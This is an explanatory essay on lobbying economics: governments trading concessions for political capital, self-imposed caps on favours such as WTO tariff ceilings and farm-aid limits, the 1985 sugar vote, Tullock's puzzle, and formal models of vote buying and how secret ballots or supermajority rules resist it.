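Lobbying disappears at Z = 1 only because the government commits its capital first. Langtry finds that when both sides choose at the same time and α is 3, the government never puts more than 9/16 of a law's stake into a contest. The group then lobbies with 3/16 of the stake and wins a quarter of the time, however much capital the government has left. To deter lobbying completely, a government has to convince groups in advance that it will use as much capital as needed.

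### Conceding some laws to win the rest

Suppose there are 16 laws, each worth 100 to its group and costing the public 300, and the government has 400 of political capital, so Z is 0.25. Without deals, the government puts 25 into each contest and wins eight on average. The groups spend 400 on lobbying, and the public loses 2,400.

If deals are possible, a group that expects to spend 25 for an even chance of winning 100 would pay up to 75 to be sure of winning. Conceding the law frees the 25 of capital the government would have used on it, but that capital does less good when added to contests already under way, so the government needs another 25 to make up the difference. Any contribution between 25 and 75 therefore leaves both better off.

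Each deal gives the government more capital to defend fewer laws. The remaining groups' prospects get worse, so they offer more, and the government can demand more. Bargaining stops when the government has conceded six laws for 100 each. It then has 1,000 to defend the other ten, which are worth 100 each to their groups, and that is just enough to deter them all. The government wins every remaining contest because, as long as it might lose some, a group will offer more for a deal than the minimum the government would accept. In this example, the government saves ten laws instead of eight, and the public loses 1,800 instead of 2,400.

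Once the government can win every remaining contest, conceding another law would bring a contribution of 100 and free 100 of capital, but cost 300. It makes no more deals if α is above 2. If some laws are more harmful than others, it concedes the least harmful ones, because a group pays according to its own gain, not the harm.

In this version, total contributions are half the difference between the total stakes and the government's original capital. If the government had 800 of capital instead of 400, it would take 400 in contributions instead of 600 and concede four laws instead of six. With 1,600 it would concede none. So when deals are possible, interest groups spend steadily less as the government gets stronger, without the initial rise shown in the table. But at any strength below Z = 1, they pay more in contributions than they would have spent on lobbying without deals (600 against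 400 in the example). A ban on deals would reduce the money in politics but leave the public worse off.

Langtry suggests this is why governments rarely lose votes in parliament, since weak ones avoid fights they might lose. The prediction still roughly holds with only ten groups. In one simulation, the government concedes three laws and commits 89% of the stakes to defending the others, which gives it a 94% chance of winning each one.

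Langtry also asks whether citizens would want to give their government more capital. When α is 3, each unit they provide reduces their harm from conceded laws by 1.5 units. No individual would contribute voluntarily, because the benefit is shared with everyone else, but in the model voters elect a candidate who promises to collect the same amount from each citizen.

### Where the drug deal departs from the model

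The model predicts that an industry will pay its full stake, but the drug companies probably paid less. In June 2009 DeParle raised two measures that the industry feared: a 15% rebate on drugs in Medicare's drug programme, which the White House estimated would raise $90 billion over ten years, and a tax change on drug advertising worth $10 billion. Backers of a third measure, drug importation, said it could save consumers up to $80 billion (Gentry, 2009, *Senators agree?*). The three measures add up to as much as $180 billion, against the $80 billion that the industry agreed to give. The true stake was smaller if the measures were unlikely to pass. Although PhRMA's lobbyist wrote that the rebate could not get 60 votes and "isn't even a real threat", it was the kind of threat that McChesney described.

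It is also unclear how much of the payment counts as political capital. Pear (2009) reported in *Federal Saving From Lowering of Drug Prices Is Unclear* that the government would receive none of the savings from the doughnut-hole discounts, so they could not help pay for wider insurance coverage. The Medicaid rebates and the fee could help pay for it, which made the bill easier to pass. The advertisements fit the model better, and Langtry relies on emails showing that White House staff influenced their content. But industry and Democratic officials told Baker that the advertising resulted from the deal and was not its goal.

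The industry's most valuable contribution may have been its decision not to fight the bill. Langtry's model leaves this out, because each group in it cares about one law and cannot attack the others. The drug companies could have campaigned against the whole reform, so besides paying for their concession, they could demand something in return for staying neutral. An industry with that power should get better terms than the model predicts.

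In the model, conceding a law takes the government no effort, but the White House had to work for months to deliver its concession. In December 2009 Senator Byron Dorgan, a Democrat, proposed an amendment allowing drug imports. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in favor, short of the 60 votes needed. Roll Call's *Senate Rejects Measure to Reintroduce Prescription Drug Importation* (2009) described intense White House lobbying against the amendment and counted 24 Democrats who voted no after supporting the idea the year before. The deal was supposed to give the administration political capital, but the administration had to use some of it against its own allies to protect the deal.

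### Who controls the political capital

The White House fought Dorgan's amendment because it feared that the drug companies would turn against the reform. In the model, a group hands over its support once and for all, but the industry could withdraw its support until the bill passed. Langtry quotes an email in which a Democratic strategist told PhRMA's lobbyist of a warning that if the deal's limits "were violated the money would go elsewhere". Support that can be withdrawn gives a group a say over the government's other decisions. A government is safer relying on its own majority, staff and information, or on contributions it receives in full before it concedes anything.

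The committee seats and ministerial posts that help a government win votes can also attract interest groups, because they give their holders power. Universities represented by a senator on the appropriations committee got larger returns on lobbying. Billy Tauzin, the congressman who steered the 2003 Medicare drug law through his committee, later became PhRMA's president, a move that Obama attacked in a campaign advertisement.

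In the example of the 16 laws, suppose citizens raise the government's capital from 400 to 1,600. Without deals, this ends 400 of lobbying. But if two groups can compete to steer the extra 1,200, and each values control of it at 1,200, Tullock's formula implies they will spend 600 between them. The stronger government would then attract more lobbying than the weak one. Langtry's result therefore depends on capital that outsiders cannot redirect, and seats or jobs that officials hand out at their discretion are unlikely to meet that condition.

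The model also assumes that the government counts the public's whole loss, but officials may care little about welfare, as in a menu auction. If they count only half the harm, they treat a law that costs the public 300 as a loss of 150. Conceding it brings them 200 in contributions and freed capital, so they concede all 16 laws. The public loses 4,800, twice what it would lose if deals were banned. Giving such officials more capital does not help, because they still concede every law and keep the capital for other purposes.

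Nobody has measured α or Z for a real government, so nobody can tell from the 2009 deal alone whether the White House was protecting more important parts of the reform or giving up too much. The deal's secrecy made this harder for voters to judge. Langtry suggests allowing special treatment but stopping members of the government from using contributions to enrich themselves. Officials could still sell all 16 laws under this rule, since they might want the capital for re-election or another political project.

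A stricter rule would let the government use contributions only in the fight for which it accepted them. In a variant of the model where capital has no other use, the government stops making deals as soon as it can win the remaining contests, even if α is below 2. Officials who count half the harm would then concede six laws instead of 16. Advertisements for a particular bill nearly meet this condition because nobody can reuse them for another purpose, whereas a donation to the president's party can pay for almost anything.

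## Limits on tariffs and farm subsidies: gaining by giving up power

In Langtry's model, a weak government improves its position by selling some favours and using the proceeds to refuse others. It may also do better with fewer favours to sell. Governments often accept limits on what they can give interest groups, and two of the clearest examples are in trade and farming.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties, promise not to raise their tariffs above a ceiling set for each product, called a bound duty. If a member exceeds a ceiling, other members can file a complaint and, if they win and it does not comply, retaliate against its exports.

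American farm programmes have limits too. For decades after the 1930s they supported farmers mainly by raising prices. In 1996 Congress introduced direct payments with annual caps, and in 2002 it tightened some of those caps. Farm law also limits what one person can receive from the main programmes. A WTO agreement added a ceiling on American farm support that distorts trade, and that ceiling fell from $23.1 billion in 1995 to $19.1 billion in 2000.

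Taxpayers have an obvious interest in such limits, but it is less clear why officials who trade favours for political support would accept them. Drazen and Limão (2004) argue in *Government Gains from Self-Restraint* that a limit can get officials better terms from the lobby.

### How a cap changes the bargain

In the model, the government cares about public welfare and also about something a lobby can supply. A regional industry, for example, might keep people employed or bring its members out to vote. The lobby wants money in return. The government first decides whether to cap the amount it can pay, and the two sides then bargain. Both know everything relevant, and neither can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

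Suppose the lobby gives the government an amount of help *g*, which costs the lobby *g* and is worth 4√g to the government, so each extra unit of help is worth less than the one before. In return, the government gives the lobby a transfer T, which costs the government T. The government nets 4√g − T and the lobby nets T − g. If they have equal bargaining power, they agree on the deal that maximizes the product of these gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed this standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950.

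Without a cap, the government and the lobby choose the amount of help, *g*, that gives them the largest total gain, 4√g − g, and use the transfer to divide it. One more unit of help is worth 2/√g to the government and costs the lobby 1, so they stop at g = 4, where the two are equal and the total gain is 8 − 4 = 4. An equal split requires a transfer of 6, which leaves the government with 8 − 6 = 2 and the lobby with 6 − 4 = 2.

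Now suppose the government has capped the transfer at 4. If the lobby still supplied 4 units of help it would gain nothing, so it supplies less. The two sides choose *g* to maximise

(4√g − 4)(4 − g),

which is largest when 3g − 2√g − 4 = 0. This gives √g ≈ 1.54 and g ≈ 2.36. The help is worth about 6.14, so the government nets 2.14, and the lobby nets 4 − 2.36 = 1.64.

| Cap on the transfer | Help supplied | Government nets | Lobby nets |
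|---|---|---|---|
| None (transfer is 6) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

The government gains because the cap makes it more expensive to give the lobby a larger share. Without a cap, one more dollar for the lobby costs the government a dollar. Under the cap, the lobby can get more only by supplying less help. At 2.36 units, a small cut in its help costs the government about 1.3 times what it saves the lobby, so the bargain leaves the lobby with less.

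A cap that is too low hurts the government, because the help it loses is worth more than the money it saves. In the example, the government does best with a cap of about 3.7, and any cap below 2 leaves it worse off than having no cap. Taxpayers would choose a lower cap, since they pay for the transfer while officials get the help. Even so, the cap officials prefer saves taxpayers more than a third of the transfer.

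The government's gain from a cap disappears in a menu auction, in which the lobby makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. A lone lobby would then demand 8 for its 4 units of help, leaving the government with no net gain. Under a cap of 4, the lobby would supply one unit, worth exactly 4, and the government would still gain nothing. The cap would save taxpayers 4, but officials would have no reason of their own to adopt it. A government that could make the final offer would not want a cap either, because it would already be paying the lowest price the lobby would accept. Drazen and Limão prove that, in their model, a government gains from a binding cap only if neither side has all the bargaining power. They think shared bargaining power describes lobbying better than either extreme.

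Their evidence that governments use limits in this way is indirect, as they acknowledge, because a government is unlikely to announce that it wants a stronger bargaining position against its own supporters. In one of their examples, public-sector unions in Portugal asked for higher wages in 2002, and the government cited the European Union's limits on budget deficits as a main reason to refuse.

### Favours in other forms

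A government that caps one kind of favour can still grant others. It cannot rule out every policy that might help a lobby, and would not want to, because many also have good uses. A subsidy can support useful research, and a product standard can protect consumers. But a standard can also be written so that foreign producers find it hard to meet, which protects local firms much as a tariff does and is usually more wasteful.

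Suppose the example also includes such a favour, a standard that is worth *x* to the lobby and costs the government *x* + *x*²/4. The waste is tiny for a small favour and grows with its size. With the cap of 4, the two sides agree on a standard worth about 0.43 to the lobby, which costs the government 0.48. The government nets about 2.10 and the lobby 1.73. The government loses part of its gain from the cap but still does better than the 2 it would get without one. The cap works only because the other favours are wasteful, since both sides would be back at 2 if standards helped the lobby as efficiently as money does.

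Drazen and Limão use this to explain why governments so often help industries through tariffs and production subsidies when cash would be cheaper. Some governments may only be able to allow a kind of transfer or ban it altogether. A government with little bargaining power may then ban cash and use only the wasteful policy, accepting a smaller total gain in return for a larger share of it. In their simulation, a weak government preferred a production subsidy to cash when the value of the lobby's help levelled off quickly, but preferred cash when it levelled off more slowly.

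The more common explanation, which Tullock proposed in 1983, is that wasteful policies hide favours from voters. In Drazen and Limão's model, voters see everything and may still elect a politician who uses the wasteful policy, because it leads to smaller transfers. They may even prefer that politician to a rival who cares somewhat more about public welfare but would hand out cash. Publishing the cost of wasteful favours should reduce them if their purpose is to hide transfers, but would change little if they result from bargaining.

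Because treaties limit tariffs more tightly than other trade barriers, researchers can test whether protection shifts from one to the other. *Policy Choice* (2011), by Limão and Tovar Rodriguez, studied Turkey, which had limited its tariffs through the WTO and an agreement with the European Union. It found that these commitments made other trade barriers more likely and more restrictive, but not by enough to cancel the tariff cuts. Chad Bown and Patricia Tovar found a similar shift in India, where products whose tariffs had fallen most in the 1990s were later more likely to receive special duties against cheap imports. India had made most of those cuts because of an economic crisis, not a treaty, so its experience is better evidence about lower tariffs in general than about treaty limits. Both studies suggest that lobbies recover some of the protection they lose to a limit, though in Turkey,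 at least, they did not recover all of it.

### Two related arguments

Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan argued in 1998 that the waste caused by taxes restrains lobbies. If a tax wastes 10 cents for every dollar it raises, a transfer of $100 costs taxpayers $110. If it wastes 50 cents, the same transfer costs them $150, so they have more reason to fight it, and the lobby ends up with less. A reform that makes taxes more efficient could therefore lead to larger transfers. The argument assumes that taxpayers can organise, which Aidt's result and Olson's reasoning about large groups both make doubtful. As Drazen and Limão point out, it also leaves out the government, so it cannot explain why officials would choose the wasteful tax. In their model, no group opposes the lobby, and officials choose the limit because they benefit from it.

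Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, also in 1998, treated trade treaties as commitments, or limits that a government sets on its own later choices and cannot easily undo. In their model, investors who expect a tariff put too much money into the industry it will protect. Once they have built the factories, the government and the industry's lobby both gain from agreeing on a tariff, but by then the government has already suffered the loss from the misplaced investment.

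Suppose that cost is 3 and the later bargain produces a total gain of 4. A government that gets half of the gain receives 2, so it ends up 1 worse off than if it had bound itself to free trade. A government that gets 90% receives 3.6 and is better off without the treaty. Here too, the weak government wants the limit, but because it cannot trust itself to refuse the lobby later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Drazen and Limão's government, by contrast, wants the same thing before and during the bargain, and the cap gets it better terms.

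### What makes a limit hold

Both sides have a reason to abandon the cap once bargaining has begun. Together they gain 3.78 with a cap of 4 and could gain 4 without one. They could agree, for example, on 4 units of help for a transfer of 5.75, which would give the government 2.25 and the lobby 1.75. But if the lobby expects the government to lift the cap, the cap no longer strengthens the government's position. The cap therefore has to be hard to lift during bargaining.

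Drazen and Limão also consider a lobby that can bargain over the cap. A binding cap then survives only if the government is stronger when the two sides write the rules than when they divide the favours. They think this is likely, partly because a law or treaty usually covers many industries. A lobby that paid to remove the limit would pay for a change that benefits all the others, so each has a reason to leave the cost to someone else. The single vote on a whole list of military bases discouraged individual members of Congress in a similar way.

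A treaty also lets foreign governments punish a breach. In 1997 the European Union complained to the WTO about an American tax break for companies that sold exports through shell companies in tax havens. By 2003 the WTO had authorised retaliation of up to $4 billion, and Congress repealed the tax break in 2004, after the European Union began retaliating. Retaliation gives exporters in other industries a reason to lobby for compliance.

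Many ceilings are too high to matter, like a cap of 7 in the example. India's average ceiling is about 50%, roughly three times the average tariff it charges, so its officials can raise many tariffs a lot without breaking a promise. Enforcement has also weakened because the WTO's appeals body has no judges, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. In September 2026 the United States prevented the WTO from starting to choose new judges, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported.

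The United States has also exceeded its own tariff ceilings. The World Trade Institute (2026), a research centre in Bern, observed that countries mostly comply with trade rules because they share an interest in them, and called American policy since April 2025 "a complete outlier". According to World Trade Scanner's *US Claims Huge Payments Deficits to Justify Tariff at WTO*, the temporary 10% surcharge that replaced the emergency tariffs in February 2026 came on top of the ceilings. The government defended the surcharge under a WTO exception for countries with balance-of-payments problems.

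Domestic law restricted the president more than the treaty did, because it required the surcharge to end after 150 days. Section 301, the law behind the tariffs that followed, sets no maximum rate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026). The new tariffs lapse after four years, but the president can renew them. He has to hold hearings and collect comments before changing them, so he can no longer alter rates overnight. Limiting one power led him to use a slower one, much as a cap on cash payments leads governments to grant favours through product standards instead.

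These breaches do not refute the bargaining model, in which the government wants help resisting its own lobbies. The president wanted the tariffs himself, to raise revenue and pressure other countries. A ceiling can help officials who want to refuse a lobby, but it does much less to restrain the leader of a large country who wants to exceed it and does not fear retaliation.

### Farm aid outside the limits

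The United States has expanded farm aid by working around its limits without openly breaking them. In December 2025 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) promised farmers $12 billion, according to USDA's *Trump Administration Announces $12 Billion Farmer Bridge Payments for American Farmers* (2025). Up to $11 billion of it was for growers of row crops such as corn and cotton. AgriNews (2025) reported that the programme limited payments to $155,000 per recipient and excluded farmers with incomes above $900,000. These rules spread the money among more farms and reduced what any one large farm could gain, but they applied only to this programme, and the department could announce another.

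In October 2026 it did so, offering $8 billion for fuel costs. The department paid for this under the charter of the Commodity Credit Corporation, according to Salina Post's *Details on $8 billion in relief from USDA for farmers* (2026). The corporation is a government body that can borrow from the Treasury, which lets the department start a programme without a new vote in Congress. Payments follow a uniform formula based on planted acres and estimated losses, so an individual farmer has nothing to gain from lobbying for a larger cheque. But the department still sets a rate for each crop, and it invited fruit and vegetable growers and fishermen to send in data on their fuel costs. This gives their trade associations a reason to lobby.

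The fuel payments were part of more than $15 billion the administration promised farmers in the weeks before the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *Trump administration promises US farmers $15 billion in weeks before the midterms* (2026). At least $5 billion of that was loan guarantees, which cost the government much less than payments of the same size. The regular programmes, whose limits Congress had debated and set in law, were due to pay $13.8 billion for the 2025 crop year. A farm economist at Kansas State University estimated that the fuel payments would more than cover the rise in farmers' fuel costs. The timing suggests the administration was competing for rural votes, and there is no direct evidence that it was responding to lobbying.

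A ceiling on everything the department can spend, including emergency aid, would be harder to get around than a limit on each programme. But it would also slow down help after a drought or a flood, and Congress could still vote for more spending. AgWeb's *Christmas Comes Early* cited a report that farmers were on track to receive nearly $40 billion in special aid in 2025 even before the December package, and much of that came from a law Congress had passed a year earlier. The WTO ceiling of $19.1 billion on trade-distorting farm support is harder for Congress to change. But the United States initially decides which of its payments count towards that ceiling, and while the WTO's appeals body has no judges, it could appeal any ruling against it and leave the dispute unresolved.

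## The 1985 sugar vote and the price of a majority

Limits on farm payments do little about sugar, because the United States supports its growers mainly through the price consumers pay. In September 1985 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to lower that price. By one estimate, about $192,000 in campaign contributions decided the vote and brought the sugar industry more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 per dollar contributed. The journalist Tim Harford, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox*, credits the estimate to the economist Thomas Stratmann. If it is right, influencing a whole legislature can cost very little, and giving a decision to hundreds of people instead of one minister may do little to protect it.

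### What the contributions bought

Stratmann compared members' votes on farm bills with the money they had received. He estimated that $3,000 from the sugar industry's political action committees (PACs) made a member almost certain to vote its way, and that without the money the industry would have lost 203 to 210 instead of winning 267 to 146. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites these results and the $192,000, which appears to be 64 switched votes at $3,000 each. The $5 billion is roughly five years of transfers from consumers to producers under the sugar programme, which government auditors estimated at $1.1 billion a year around 1990.

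But the amendment would have kept the programme and lowered its support price, then 18 cents a pound, by one cent a year through 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Cuts in Sugar, Dairy Subsidies*. American growers produced roughly 12 billion pounds of sugar a year, so each cent was worth about $120 million a year to them. The support price would have been one cent lower in the first year of the five-year farm bill, two cents lower in the second, and three cents lower in each of the last three. If market prices had fallen as much, growers would have lost about $1.4 billion in total.

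The industry also spent more than $192,000, since it could not know in advance which 64 votes would matter. Abler (1989), in *Campaign Contributions and Voting on Farm Legislation*, found that 313 of the 413 members in his data received sugar money between 1983 and 1986, an average of $2,364 each in 1987 dollars, or about $740,000 in total. At that total, the return falls to roughly $1,900 per dollar, still hundreds of times the return universities earned by lobbying for earmarks.

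Even this assumes that the money changed the result. Of the 266 members who voted with the industry, 253 had received its money, compared with 60 of the 147 who voted against it. Sugar PACs may have bought votes, or they may have helped to elect people who already agreed with them. Abler estimated both effects together. In his 1989 draft, the evidence for vote buying changed with the statistical method, and in two of three versions members with more sugar money were more likely to vote against the industry. The published article, *Campaign Contributions and House Voting on Sugar and Dairy Legislation* (1991), concluded that almost all of the association between contributions and votes came from helping to elect friendly members.

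Other factors also influenced the 1985 vote. The chairman of the agriculture committee appealed to members who worried about imported shoes, textiles and cars, and Leon Panetta, then a California congressman, said that the farm groups had agreed to back each other's programmes. Vote trading of this kind can save a subsidy without any campaign contributions.

Two later votes provide a better test. In 2013 the industry defeated a similar amendment by only 221 to 206. It then raised its contributions to House members by more than half, after inflation, and in 2018 it won by 278 to 137. Economists compared the two votes in each of the 93 districts whose vote changed, and estimated that $15,500 from the industry lowered a member's chance of voting for reform from about 75% to 20%. This method rules out lasting loyalties as an explanation. But in 32 of these districts, a new member who opposed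 reform had replaced one who supported it, and the industry may have given to newcomers it already knew were friendly. Contributions probably change some votes on narrow issues like sugar, but fewer than Stratmann's figures imply.

### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere and colleagues report a similar gap in 2000, when defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties and the government spent $134 billion on defence contracts. Legal limits do not explain the gap, because only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the $10,000 maximum, and 40% of the 500 largest companies had no PAC. In an ordinary market, returns as high as those from the sugar vote would attract new donors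 until the returns fell.

Ansolabehere and colleagues answer that most giving is a form of participation, like giving to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of $115 each, which is too little for a donor to expect a subsidy in return. If donors were buying policy, campaign spending should grow with government spending, as John Lott argued. They tested this on elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000. Campaign spending rose in step with personal income, and once they accounted for income, state spending had no effect. This is better evidence than Lott's national totals, because income and government spending grew almost together nationally but diverged somewhat within states, which makes their effects easier to separate.

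The desire to take part in politics explains small donors' contributions well, but it explains spending by organised interest groups much less well. These groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs, and few people hire lobbyists because they enjoy taking part in politics.

A second answer is competition among politicians. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, argues that a bill can pass with many different majorities, so a group of legislators that charges too much will be replaced by a cheaper one. This could explain a low price, but it does not explain why other interest groups don't notice the low price and bid it up.

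Harford's answer is that voters would punish legislators for selling most of what government does. A legislator who sold Social Security would lose the next election, so only obscure favours are for sale, which keeps the total spent on them small. But legislators should also charge more for favours that risk votes, so where the price is low, voters are probably not watching. The sugar programme, for example, costs each American roughly $10 a year.

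Returns may also be uncertain, and a calculation based on a famous victory leaves out the contributions that achieved nothing. But for the sugar industry's $740,000 to have earned only an ordinary profit on a $1.4 billion prize, the money would have had to change the outcome only about once in 1,900 attempts. Uncertainty can therefore solve the puzzle only if contributions hardly ever change the outcome.

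Ansolabehere and colleagues think this is close to the truth. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in three out of four tests the money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. They also analysed how often House members voted with the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican moved it by more than 30. When they looked only at changes in each member's score over time, the effect of money disappeared. Broad scores like these could hide an effect on a few obscure votes, where neither the member's party nor district has a strong view. Stratmann himself found that the money decided only two of the ten farm votes he studied.

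### How a majority can cost almost nothing

Another possible solution to the puzzle is that majorities really are cheap to buy. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) shows how a lobby could exploit the fact that one vote rarely decides anything.

Suppose a chamber of 101 members is about to vote on a bill that would cost each of them $10,000 if it passed, however they voted. A lobby promises each member $1 for voting yes, or $10,001 if the bill would have failed without that vote. If fewer than 50 of the others vote yes, the bill fails anyway, and if more than 50 do, it passes anyway. In both cases a yes vote earns $1. If exactly 50 do, a yes vote passes the bill, which costs the member $10,000 but earns $10,001. Voting yes leaves each member $1 better off than voting no, whatever the others do, so all 101 vote yes. The bill would then have passed without any one of those votes, so the lobby pays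 only $101 for a bill that costs the members about $1 million.

A single official with the same $10,000 at stake would have charged a hundred times as much. All the members would rather reject the bill, but promising each other to vote no does not help, because each still gains a dollar by breaking the promise.

The scheme works only if the lobby can see how everyone voted and members believe it would pay about $510,000 if the vote were as close as 51 to 50. It fails under a unanimity rule, because every yes vote is then decisive. It becomes more expensive if members can make binding agreements with each other, which is one benefit of disciplined parties. If the lobby can offer only a flat payment for a yes vote, Dal Bó finds that it must fully compensate a bare majority, which in the example costs 51 times $10,000, or $510,000.

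Flat payments can be cheaper than that if members do not know each other's views. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a lobby that wants to be certain of winning and members who each privately know how much the bill would hurt them. Suppose each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000. In a committee of three, buying two votes costs $10,000 each, or $20,000 in total. Offering all three members the same bribe costs slightly more than $2,963 each, or about $8,900 in total. The third bribe makes any one vote less likely to be decisive, and members accept less for a vote that probably will not matter. By the same formula, a lobby could buy all 101 members of the larger chamber for about $400 each, or $40,000 in total.

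Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest plan always involves bribing at least about 50% more members than the votes required, or every member if the chamber is too small for that. Jimmy Hoffa, the Teamsters leader, seems to have used similar reasoning when he tried to bribe a jury in the 1960s. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an informer's testimony suggests that he wanted jurors to think he had already bought the rest.

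The sugar industry's small payments to three quarters of the House resemble these schemes, but they would look the same if the industry were simply supporting members who already favored it. Cheap capture should also attract rival lobbies. Dal Bó accepts that competition from a rival ends cheap capture, but argues that it can survive if entry costs rivals even a little.

### When an opponent can answer

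*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest between two lobbies over a bill. One lobby wants the bill to pass and makes its offers to legislators first. The other sees those offers before making its own, and would pay up to W to stop the bill. In the simplest version, legislators do not care about the bill and take the better offer, and those who receive nothing from the first lobby vote no.

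If the first lobby pays only 51 of the 101 members, its opponent needs to win back just one of them and would pay up to W to do so. The first lobby must then offer each of the 51 at least W. If it pays all 101, the opponent has to win back 51, and offering each member W/51 is enough to make that unprofitable.

| Members the first lobby pays | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each | Total |
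|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 60 | 10 | W/10 | 6W |
| 75 | 25 | W/25 | 3W |
| 101 | 51 | W/51 | about 2W |

The opponent spends nothing in the end, but the amount it is ready to spend sets the price of a majority, so the price is low if no opponent is ready to spend anything. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019) tested the model with volunteers playing the lobbies, and they bought supermajorities as it predicts. In real legislatures, a large majority is weak evidence of vote buying, because all of these models predict one and so does the simpler theory that most members liked the bill.

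### Thresholds and chambers

The same arithmetic applies to a two-thirds rule, under which a bill needs 68 of 101 votes. If a lobby pays every member to vote yes, its opponent can defeat the bill by winning back 34 of them, so the lobby must pay each member W/34, or about 3W in total. But the rule makes it cheaper to block a bill. If a lobby pays all 101 members to vote no, its opponent has to win over 68 of them, so blocking costs only about 1.5W.

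| Rule | Cost of passing a bill | Cost of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of 101 | 2W | 2W |
| Simple majority of 435 | 2W | 2W |
| Two-thirds of 101 | 3W | 1.5W |
| Simple majority in each of two chambers of 101 | 4W | 2W |

In this model, a second chamber is the better protection. The lobby must secure both chambers, because the opponent can attack the bill in whichever one is weaker, but the cost of blocking a bill stays the same.

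A high voting threshold protects the public only if an interest group needs the votes to get or keep a favour. In 1985 the sugar industry was trying to block a change, so requiring a two-thirds majority for amendments would have helped it. A legislature could instead let each subsidy lapse after a few years unless two-thirds of both chambers renewed it. The drawback is that useful programmes would lapse too, and their beneficiaries would have to lobby to keep them.

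A second chamber or a higher voting threshold does little against the scheme Dal Bó describes. A second chamber costs the lobby another $101, and a higher threshold adds nothing until it reaches unanimity. Dal Bó suggests letting members vote secretly, before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity for it. If all members must agree to that requirement, the lobby can block it by compensating one member in full, which raises its cost from $101 to $10,000. If any one member can impose the requirement, the lobby has to compensate everyone in full, but then each member has a veto over everything. Dal Bó sees a milder version in Congress, where leaders can send a bill through extra committees and so raise the effective majority it needs.

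Adding members to a chamber raises the price of a majority less than one might expect. When a lobby faces an opponent, the price is nearly the same for a chamber of 435 members as for one of 101. When it has no opponent and members are unsure of each other's views, the formula of Louis-Sidois and Musolff puts the price at about $83,000 for 435 members, roughly double the price for 101. That doubling assumes that each member of the larger chamber loses as much when the bill passes. If a larger chamber divides the same harm among more members, each will sell their vote for less. Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, found that a larger body is harder to buy when there is only one lobby, but may be easier to buy when lobbies compete.

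### Members drawn by lot

Some reformers would draw legislators by lot, as courts draw jurors. A lobby cannot cultivate such members for years beforehand, and they need no campaign money. The lobby would also find it harder to guess what these strangers would accept. *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty* (Tyutin and Zaporozhets, 2017) found that this kind of uncertainty makes it harder to capture a legislature for almost nothing.

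The draw gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose officials will pick 101 members from a pool of 10,000. A lobby could promise everyone in the pool a payment for voting yes if drawn, and it would owe nothing to the other 9,899. The main obstacle is that someone in the pool would probably report the offer. After the draw, the lobby has only 101 people to approach, and they don't have to worry about re-election. Hoffa's jurors were in this position. Drawing members by lot therefore protects a decision best when the vote soon follows the draw. The auditors in Brazil's audit lottery, by contrast, could take their time because they were professionals with careers to lose.

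### Secret votes

A secret ballot defeats Dal Bó's scheme because a lobby that cannot see how members voted cannot reward decisive votes. The lobby can still promise payments that depend on the result, but it must then compensate 51 members in full, which raises the price in the example from $101 to $510,000. Secrecy adds little against a lobby that makes only flat payments for votes, since those already cost $510,000. This fits Morgan and Várdy's finding that a secret ballot is an effective defence when lobbies compete but much less so against a single lobby.

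The history of elections gives some support. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that American presidential campaigns of the 1880s and 1890s spent about three times as large a share of national income as later campaigns typically did. Spending collapsed in the first decade of the twentieth century, after states had introduced the secret ballot, which made it nearly impossible to buy votes on election day. Civil service and campaign finance reforms came in the same period, so the decline cannot be attributed to the secret ballot alone.

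The usual reply is that secrecy also hides legislators' votes from their constituents. Dal Bó builds this into his model. Suppose each member loses $10,000 if a bad bill passes, plus $2,000 worth of re-election chances if constituents see them vote for it. With public votes, the lobby must pay all 101 members $2,000 each to make up for the lost re-election chances, or $202,000 in total. With secret votes, constituents cannot tell who was responsible and blame everybody, so the bill costs each member $12,000. The lobby must then pay 51 members $12,000 each, or $612,000 in total, so secrecy is the better protection.

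If voters punish harder, so that a yes vote costs a member $20,000, the lobby pays 51 members $30,000 each, about $1.5 million, whether votes are secret or public. Public voting is then better, because voters can remove the members who sold their votes and keep the honest ones. In this chamber, public voting becomes better once the punishment exceeds about $10,200, slightly more than the member's own loss from the bill.

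Dal Bó concludes that voters in an election should vote in secret, since they answer to nobody, and that legislators should vote in public if their constituents are attentive and well informed. Few constituents pay attention to sugar, but secrecy would also apply to the votes they do follow. If party and district explain most of what members do, secrecy would weaken the strongest restraints on them in order to remove a smaller influence. Public voting is also risky when the government is buying votes, because it can promise a district a road if its member's vote proves decisive, and voters may then reward the member for supporting a bad bill.

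### Paying for opposition

In the two-lobby model, a lobby gives up if its opponent would spend more than about half of what the bill is worth to the lobby. If that threat is credible, the opponent need not spend anything, so funded opposition looks cheap. A government could give a consumer body a reserve fund for research, advertising and lobbying against favours to narrow interests, and give it enough time to respond between a bill's last amendment and the final vote.

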